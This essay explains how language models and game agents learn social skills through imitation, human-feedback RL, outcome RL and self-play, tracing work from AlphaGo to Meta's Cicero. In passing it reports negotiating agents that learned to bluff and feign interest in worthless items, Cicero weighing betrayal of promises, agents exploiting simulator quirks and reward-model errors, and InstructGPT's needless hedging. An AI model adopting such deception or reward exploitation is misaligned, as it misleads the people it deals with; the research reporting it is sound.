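# From imitating people to reinforcement learning and self-play: forecasting where AI systems will get their social skills

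## How models learn from imitation, feedback, outcomes and opponents

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text, producing a base model. Later they apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely.

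Language models first learned to deal with people through pretraining, because people argue, console, flatter and bargain in writing. Pretraining gives a model some social cognition, meaning the abilities needed to understand, predict and influence other agents. Since 2024, developers have spent a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, and researchers have begun to train language models against copies of themselves. The share of future systems' social cognition that comes from human examples rather than contests depends a good deal on what each kind of training rewards.

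Selling a used bicycle by chat shows how the main kinds differ. Suppose the seller lists it at $200 and the buyer privately hopes to pay $140. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a nearly identical situation in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They paid crowd workers to haggle over real Craigslist listings, including bikes, and collected 6,682 dialogues. Their scoring rule gives the seller 1 at the asking price, the buyer 1 at the buyer's own target, and both 0 at the midpoint, here $170. A sale at $185 therefore gives the seller 0.5 and the buyer −0.5. Bargaining over the price is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain equals the other's loss. Walking away is not zero-sum, because the rule gives −1 when the talks fail, which both sides would rather avoid.

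### Imitation

Pretraining minimises the next-token cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the network gives. If a human seller wrote "$180" and the network gave that token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69. If the network gave it a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training raises the probability of what the person wrote.

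The sale price does not appear in this formula. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small networks with this loss on 5,808 human dialogues about dividing up books, hats and balls. The networks wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They averaged 4.7 points out of ten against people, who averaged 5.8. In negotiations over Craigslist listings, He and colleagues found the same weakness. They plausibly attributed it to how common phrases like "deal" are in records of negotiation, which leads a model that predicts common phrases to agree early. One of their imitation bots offered $52 for a fitness tracker listed at $60, then accepted $60 in its next message.

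Those networks were tiny, and a modern base model can imitate a hard bargainer if the preceding text suggests one. But it still imitates the seller that the context makes likely, whether or not that seller does well.

### Human feedback

Human-feedback RL (RLHF) rewards the answers that people prefer. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From the rankings they trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer of any pair the higher score. Then they trained the language model to maximise

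$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \omega \,\big], \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt $x$ comes from a collection $D$, and the answer $y$ comes from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training (RL researchers use "policy" for a model that acts, hence the $\pi$). $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The ratio $\omega$ compares the answer's probability now with its probability under that copy. On average, its logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the frozen one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If training has made a reply ten times as probable as before, the penalty for that reply is $2.3\beta$.

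The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates the raters. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, presents the penalty as a way to limit over-optimisation, where a model finds answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. The penalty also keeps the model close to human language, which matters more for social skill. When He and colleagues rewarded a bot that wrote word by word for the sale price it got, three sentences came to make up 81.6% of everything it wrote. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty and also mixed ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, so the model continued to learn by imitation during RL.

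For the bicycle, the raters would compare a bare refusal of a $150 offer with a reply that thanks the buyer, mentions the new brake pads and proposes $185. They would probably prefer the courteous reply, and the model would learn to write like that. It would not learn whether courtesy sells bicycles, because in this set-up the episode ends after a single reply. The model may also pick up unintended habits. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility.

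### Outcomes

In outcome-based RL, the reward depends on a check of the result, such as whether an answer is correct, a test passes or a game is won. In the bicycle example, the reward is the score at the end of the haggling. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

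GRPO takes a question $q$ and has the model make a group of $G$ complete attempts, or rollouts, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. Each attempt gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model tries to sell the bicycle four times and gets $200, $185, $170 and no deal. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, their mean is 0.125, and the advantages come out at about 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training makes the first two conversations more likely and the other two less likely. The $170 sale loses ground even though it closed, because the model did better elsewhere in the group.

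The model then maximises this objective, here in the whole-answer form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prints:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

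$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that made the attempts, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely attempt $i$ has become since then. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to change the model drastically based on one batch. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is again the KL divergence, with the same $\beta$ and frozen reference model.

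Without the clip and the penalty, each update follows the policy gradient, which is the average of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$, where $\nabla_\theta$ means the change in $\theta$ that raises the quantity fastest. *DeepSeekMath* points out how close this is to imitation. Both methods adjust log-probabilities, but imitation raises the probability of human text with a constant weight of 1, while the policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of the model's own text according to how well that text worked.

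The older algorithm, PPO, trains another network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids the extra network by using the group's average, but it needs more samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO often runs with far more attempts per prompt than related algorithms; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The attempts also have to differ in result. If all four bicycles sell for $185, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. More generally, *OR Else* (2026) says the estimate is more informative when the group is larger and its rewards are more varied. GRPO can use rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* took them from a reward model it had trained on judgements of whether answers were correct.

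What a seller learns from outcomes depends on the buyer. Suppose the buyer is a script that raises its offer by $10 whenever the seller repeats a price. GRPO will eventually find a seller that types "$200" again and again, which earns a perfect reward. He et al. got nearly this result. Their bot practised against a fixed model that imitated human hagglers, which tended to agree after a few rounds of insistence, so the bot learned to name its price and stick to it. People closed a deal with it in 22% of chats, compared with 84% for the same design before RL.

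The bot that Lewis and colleagues trained against a fixed imitator beat that imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The plain imitation model scored higher against people, at 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations collapsed, though the bot did slightly better when negotiations ended in agreement. Lewis and colleagues also found their reward-seeking agents feigning interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, to concede it later. The human negotiators had mostly been honest, so imitation alone made this move unlikely.

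### Opponents

Self-play removes the fixed buyer. A model's opponents, partners or task-setters are now copies or earlier versions of itself. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero learned this way years before anyone tried it at scale on language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, give a clean version for two-player language games, in which one network plays both roles and an instruction at the start of the conversation tells it which. In role $p$, which is 0 for the seller and 1 for the buyer, the network tries to maximise

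$$J_p(\theta, \theta') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R_p(\tau)\right], \qquad R_1(\tau) = -R_0(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete game, $R_p$ is the final score of role $p$, $\theta$ are the parameters that play role $p$ and $\theta'$ the parameters that play the other side. Self-play sets $\theta' = \theta$ and keeps them equal after every update. The two scores always add up to zero, so there is no overall total to improve. Each role improves its own score against the other side as it currently plays:

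$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} \big(R_p(\tau) - b_p\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)\right]$$

$T_p$ is the set of turns that role $p$ takes, $s_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, and $y_t$ is the message sent at that turn. The baseline $b_p$ is a running average of role $p$'s scores. Each role needs its own baseline because one side of a game may have the easier position. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models for social games, uses separate baselines for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

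In this arrangement the stubborn seller does not stay ahead for long, because the buyer is the same network. The buyer learns that repeating $140 works just as well, or that bluffing about another bicycle across town works better. The seller then has to learn when to disbelieve the bluff.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play directly with training against a fixed opponent. The models with fixed opponents levelled off and gained less on reasoning tests outside the games. The win rates are weaker evidence. A model training against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, while the self-play model stayed between 50% and 52% against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. They take the rising win rate as a sign that the model was learning to exploit that particular opponent. But a model that was improving more generally would also win more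 against Gemini, and a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

Neither formula in this subsection includes a KL penalty or any other term that keeps the model's language close to human language. Lewis and colleagues found that when they updated both negotiators, the language drifted away from human English, so they froze one negotiator and made one update on human dialogues after every four RL updates. They still called the method self-play, which is fair in that the frozen partner was the model the learner had started from, but that partner never adapted.

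### Reinforcement learning, self-play and competition

People often use these three terms as if they came as a package. They can occur separately.

| Training set-up | RL | Self-play | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting transcripts of human haggling | no | no | only in the text |
| Solving maths problems with an answer check | yes | no | no |
| Haggling with a scripted buyer | yes | no | yes |
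| Solving coding tasks the model set itself | yes | yes | no |
| Haggling with a copy of itself | yes | yes | yes |
| Working with other models for a shared reward | yes | sometimes | no |

Most outcome-based RL on language models trains a single model on problems with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues cite Absolute Zero, in which a model practises without an opponent on coding tasks it creates, and MAPoRL, which trains several language models to collaborate. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) studies games in which both players can gain. RL could therefore grow without an increase in competitive training.

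Competition can be expected to build social skill because each side's improvement gives the other a harder task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum and illustrates it with a one-player version of the board game Go. A lone player trying to surround as much of the board as possible soon learns to line the edge with stones, which is the best solution, and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player whose stones get in the way, the game has occupied people for millennia. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a related proposal about primates, now known as the social intelligence hypothesis, that their intellect grew because of the difficulty of dealing with one another. In the version that Leibo and colleagues describe, individuals who could manipulate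 others rose in the group, so everyone else needed to be cleverer too, until anatomical limits stopped the brain from growing. For a bicycle seller, the equivalent pressure is towards theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends, even when its beliefs are false.

Leibo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and describe how it can fail. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same few strategies forever. If a learner forgets how to beat old strategies, its opponents can return to them, which is why successful self-play systems usually also train against a varied set of past versions. In their account, cooperation produces autocurricula too. For example, a village that shares a pasture has to restrain overgrazing, then get somebody to do the enforcing, then watch the enforcers. But an autocurriculum only keeps up the pressure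 to handle whoever is on the other side, so two copies of one network may get very good at handling each other without getting any better with people.

### Compute and influence

The RL share, the fraction of a model's training compute that goes to RL, is a poor proxy for how much RL has shaped the model. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days on the RL run for their largest InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second). Counting only those two runs, the RL share was about 1.6%. Yet raters preferred this InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

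Some of that gap is less impressive than it looks. The raters judged by the same kind of preference that the training had targeted, although a separate group who had supplied no training data judged similarly. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, the rate at which raters preferred InstructGPT fell to 71%, so part of what RL added was readier use of abilities the model already had from pretraining.

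The proxy can also mislead in the other direction. Pretraining provides a target at every token. For each question, *DeepSeekMath* generated 64 attempts of up to 1,024 tokens each, and got back 64 scores for as many as 65,536 tokens. RL can use a lot of compute to get little information, and in this case all of that information was about mathematics. A developer could raise the RL share severalfold with rewards like these and teach the model almost nothing about buyers.

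## 2016 to 2022: what self-play in games achieved and where it needed human data

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human players. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor trained without any human games, and it beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to 0. If a program could master Go without human examples, they might prove unnecessary elsewhere, perhaps even for social skill. Over the next five years researchers tried self-play in many other games, and it worked much better in games against opponents than in games with partners.

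### Go and chess without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move, to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. The loss was essentially the pretraining loss, with moves in place of tokens. On new positions, the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time. A copy of it then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it could beat the original network in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained a value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, to predict the winner.

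During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations and mostly explores moves that the policy network rates as likely. The search worked better with the network trained only to imitate human players than with the stronger one trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on the single best one.

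The successor was AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it one network with random starting weights, which outputs both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$. In every position of a self-play game, a search of 1,600 simulations produces a second, usually much better set of move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program plays from those. When the game ends with result $z$, training minimises

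$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the predicted result towards the actual one. The second, a cross-entropy as in pretraining, moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. So AlphaGo Zero still learns by a kind of imitation, but of its own search. The search can provide the targets because the program has the exact rules of Go and can look ahead from any position.

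After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the older program 100–0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips against its opponent's 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm but had started from human games, so this match comes close to measuring how much human data weakened the program. The comparison is imperfect because Master also used handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

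In a better-controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one on human games and the other by self-play, then had both predict the moves of professionals. The human-trained network got 54.3% right and the self-play network 49.0%. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained one. (A sentence in the main text of the manuscript gives the opposite result, but its table of errors is explicit.) Self-play had taught the network more about which positions win and less about what people do in them, but only the first matters for winning at Go.

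Still, 49.0% is high for a network trained without human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favor variations that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners encounter almost at once. Self-play could recover much of what strong human players do because it follows from the rules of Go. DeepMind (2017) said in its announcement that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

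AlphaZero showed that the result held beyond Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero's method that exploited the symmetry of the Go board, and trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each copy played a 100-game match at one minute a move. The opponents were the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and, in Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

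| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 TPUs were generating games the whole time.

### StarCraft and hide-and-seek

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time, was harder to learn. A player cannot see most of what the opponent is doing, chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and finds out whether a plan worked only after thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, still used human data to train their program, AlphaStar. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players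 in the top 22%. During RL, they added a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation-trained policy and rewarded the main agents for following build orders and other strategy statistics sampled from human games.

They also measured what each use of human data contributed, using only one map and one match-up. The ratings below are Elo ratings, with a bot that never acts rated zero. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

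| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with human strategy statistics | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent came out below the game's own "Very Easy" bot. RL that started from the imitator but had no penalty reached 1,020, only 84 points above plain imitation, and adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400. Without the penalty, the agent was presumably losing human strategies faster than it found replacements. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so RL discourages the attempt long before the agent could learn to use them well. Human games help with this problem because they supply complete plans that already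 work.

AlphaStar needed people mainly as a source of strategies to try. The reduced runs stopped at $10^{10}$ steps, and a longer run or a better way of exploring might have succeeded without human data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, relied on handcrafted rewards and some simplified rules.

AlphaStar also needed to train against more than its latest copy. Plain self-play reached nearly the same rating as the full method (1,519 against 1,540), but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing old versions. For the full training run, Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a league. Its main agents played past players, with extra games against those they found hardest to beat, while "exploiter" agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After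 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, up from 84% for the version that only imitated people.

Hide-and-seek is the best-known case of self-play producing a series of new strategies, which Leibo and colleagues had called an autocurriculum. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) put teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a space with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders earned reward while all of them stayed out of sight and lost reward when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite, and neither team earned reward for touching objects. At first the agents only ran and chased. Then the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using a ramp. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach before the search began.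 The seekers next found a quirk of the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

The agents used no human examples, and each step was a response to the previous one. This required opponents that were good at hide-and-seek, whether or not they resembled people.

### Why an opponent need not be human

There is a theorem behind this indifference to who the opponent is. Take a finite two-player zero-sum game. Let $A$ be the table of one player's results, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose among their strategies. The first player's average score is $x^\top A y$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

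$$\max_x \min_y\, x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\, x^\top A y \;=\; v$$

A strategy $x^*$ that attains the maximum on the left scores at least $v$ against every possible $y$. In a balanced game $v$ is zero, so a player using $x^*$ cannot lose on average, whether the opponent is a copy, a grandmaster, or somebody who knows $x^*$ in advance. Two training runs may find different versions of $x^*$, but each has this guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, $x^*$ means choosing each option with probability one third.

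Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, note that certain self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy, so these algorithms can solve any finite game of this kind given enough compute and a large enough network. The paper adds that team games can also qualify, since Dota 2 is equivalent to a two-player game when teammates share all their information.

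Even here, the guarantee applies only to the exact solution, which programs for large games approximate. AlphaStar, for example, played its matches anonymously, so they did not test how it would fare against people who could study it over repeated games. A safe strategy also may not take advantage of people's mistakes. At rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

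### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each keeps to their own left or right, and both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one driver keeps left with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, each scores $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ on average. The first driver's score changes by $2q - 1$ for each unit of change in $p$. If the second driver keeps left even slightly more than half the time, the first learns to keep left more often. In self-play the second driver is a copy of the first and learns the same thing, so both soon keep left every time. If the random starting weights had leaned the other way, both would have ended up keeping right.

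Both of these agents score a perfect 1 in training. In Britain, the one that learned to drive on the left still scores 1, and the other scores 0. More self-play can't fix this because both agents already have the maximum score. An agent can guarantee an expected score of one half with any partner by choosing a side at random, but it would score 1 if it followed the same convention as its partner. To do that, it needs to know which side people drive on, which it can't learn by playing copies of itself.

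Adding players causes trouble even when the whole group's gains and losses sum to zero. Suppose three players each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, the third pays each of them a dollar, and otherwise nobody pays. Once Ann and Bob have settled on each other, Carol loses $2 whatever she does. She needs Ann or Bob to choose her instead, and that depends on how they pick their allies.

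Haggling shares part of the driving problem, since a sale needs both sides to agree. When people walked away from He and colleagues' stubborn bot, they were refusing to bargain the way it had learned to.

### Experiments with partners

The negotiators that Lewis and colleagues trained in *Deal or No Deal?* showed this failure in language. They drifted away from English, and the reward did not discourage it, because two networks with a private code can strike a deal as well as two that use English. They also learned to bluff, because the two sides' interests partly conflict, and they did so in a way that a human negotiator would recognise. Self-play can apparently teach a competitive social skill while weakening the shared language needed to use it with people.

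*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score for the soups they deliver. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks constantly have to decide who goes round whom, a problem similar to the driving example. Agents that had learned by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model that imitated recorded human players generally worked better with real people than the self-play agents did.

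That seems to conflict with the bargaining experiments, where practice against a fixed imitator produced a bot that people wouldn't deal with. Incentives probably explain the difference. A bargaining bot can raise its score by exploiting the imitator's weaknesses, while a cooking bot benefits only from making up for its partner's.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is harder because it depends on communication. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints, each about a colour or a number. Agents that learn together can turn hints into an arbitrary code in which "red" means "play your third card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. The agents scored extremely well with their own training partners but badly with each other, so the codes did not carry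 over between runs.

Their remedy changes the training objective to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\,J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\,\right]$$

where $J$ is the joint score and $\phi$ randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike, such as the colours in Hanabi. If "red" might reach the partner as "blue", then a secret meaning for red is worthless. A game with ten levers shows the effect. Two players score only if they pull the same lever; nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, and two agents from different runs will match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Under other-play, both agents choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without having agreed on anything.

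Other-play, which uses no human data, improved Hanabi scores between separately trained agents and, in a small trial, with people. It removes arbitrary conventions, but it cannot discover the ones people already have. In the driving game, left and right are exact mirror images, so every policy scores one half under the other-play objective.

The most direct comparison comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and one player's units can support another's, so players need allies to do well. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) used the "no-press" version, in which players send no messages. Its self-play program, DORA, learned a two-player variant without any human data and became superhuman at it. In the full seven-player game, where a player also needs allies, the same basic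 method did badly among agents built from human games.

DORA may have failed partly because it played weakly, since the seven-player game is harder to learn. But the paper presents evidence that this game has several equilibria and that DORA had found one that human-like players do not use. Bakhtin and colleagues, a team that included DORA's creators, later attributed its failure to a policy that broke the norms and expectations of potential human allies. Human data also helps with the narrower problem of finding moves in Diplomacy, as it did in StarCraft. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA needed an extra procedure for exploring actions to play well, while the agents that began from human imitation did not use one.

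### Cicero

Meta's Cicero plays the form of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. Each turn, the seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then issue orders, which need not match what they promised. The team had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in total.

The system learned to write messages by imitating people. Bakhtin and colleagues took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict the messages in these games. To connect its messages to a strategy, they labelled each training message with an "intent", the moves that sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. They inferred these labels with another model, trained only on situations where the players seemed to be telling the truth. During play, a planning module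 supplied the intent and the language model wrote the message that a person with that plan would write.

Experts rated sample messages in 126 situations. A model given only the dialogue wrote messages consistent with its plan 76% of the time and with the state of the board 62% of the time. Adding the board and the plan as inputs raised these figures to 93% and 87%, and raised the share of messages that the experts judged notably good from 21% to 37%.

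The planner has to predict what six people will do. Pure imitation is brittle here, because a model can pick up accidental correlations between talk and action. Planning as if everybody were a perfect maximiser has DORA's problem. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced an algorithm called piKL that sits between the two. It supposes that each player $i$ picks a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

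$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected value of the position, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor, a model that imitates what people do after such a conversation. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the anchor pulls. On each iteration the algorithm computes

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \;\propto\; \tau_i(a_i)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

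where $Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)$ is the value of action $a_i$ against the current predictions for everyone else. The second formula averages the new policy with the earlier ones, and the averages settle into an equilibrium of the modified game.

Suppose England has promised to retreat. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that a person in this position keeps the promise and a 20% chance of betrayal, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more to England. With $\lambda = 1$, the first formula gives a 22% chance of betrayal, close to the imitation model's 20%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it becomes 40%, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ betrayal is practically certain. Cicero relies on this calculation during play and has no separate lie detector. The calculation weighs how people usually behave after such a message against what the sender would gain by doing something else.

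Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the result with an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat, and pulls its own fleet back as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England accepts but also asks France to move its armies off the coast, Cicero pulls back the fleet and leaves the armies where they are. This is at least a working substitute for theory of mind. Cicero's expectations about how people will act come from imitation, and its suspicion comes from planning.

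Cicero uses a much weaker anchor to choose its own moves than to predict those of other players. It picks the action that maximises $u_i + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$ with $\lambda = 0.003$. An action that is a hundred times less likely than another under the imitation model therefore needs an advantage of only 0.014 in value. So Cicero predicts that others will behave much like people, but can depart further from human play itself when another action has a higher value.

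Self-play was used to train the value function, which estimates how good a position is. In these training games, a form of piKL chose the actions for all seven players, and its anchor stayed fixed to keep play close to human play. The agents exchanged no messages in training because simulating conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. A shared imitation model was used instead, since the joint moves in human games already reflect what the players had said to each other.

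Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who did not know that one player was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No opponent sent a message during the games suggesting that they took it for a machine. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

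In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch wonders whether Cicero's success owed more to strategic planning than to dialogue, since experts had found roughly a tenth of its messages inconsistent with its plan or the board. The experts rated messages before Cicero's filters removed the worst ones, so its opponents probably saw fewer mistakes. His doubt is still reasonable, because the league results don't include a version of Cicero with the same planner and worse dialogue. Related agents from the no-press project also did very well against people without sending messages, which shows that planning close to human play can be very effective on its own, at least when the human players are silent too.

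The case for the anchor itself is stronger. Meta AI (2022) reports that piKL modelled human play better than supervised learning alone, and also gave the agent better policies. The modelling result is slightly surprising, since imitation is trained only to predict what people do. A likely explanation is that strong players look ahead, and a network that only matches patterns misses some of the moves they find that way. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same idea to Hanabi. It first uses a range of $\lambda$ values to model players of different skill, then trains a partner for them by RL. Every stage uses the same imitation model as its anchor, to stop the final policy from drifting away from human conventions.

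### From games to language models

AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence about how AI systems could learn social skills. The program could look ahead with perfect rules, learned from games with a clear winner, and used all of its skill against an opponent. Someone training a model to calm an angry customer or settle a dispute has no rules for computing what the other person will say next. The experiments with partners suggest that self-play from random weights would produce agents that understand each other but confuse everyone else.

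But language-model developers start RL from a base model rather than from random weights. The base model has read a great deal about human conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on, so the strongest negative results of this period don't apply to it directly. It is unclear whether those conventions survive a long stretch of RL. They eroded in Lewis and colleagues' negotiators. AlphaStar and Cicero avoided the problem with a KL term like InstructGPT's, but Liu and colleagues' self-play objective has no such term. If these games are a guide, whether developers include one may matter more to how a model treats people than the amount of self-play does.

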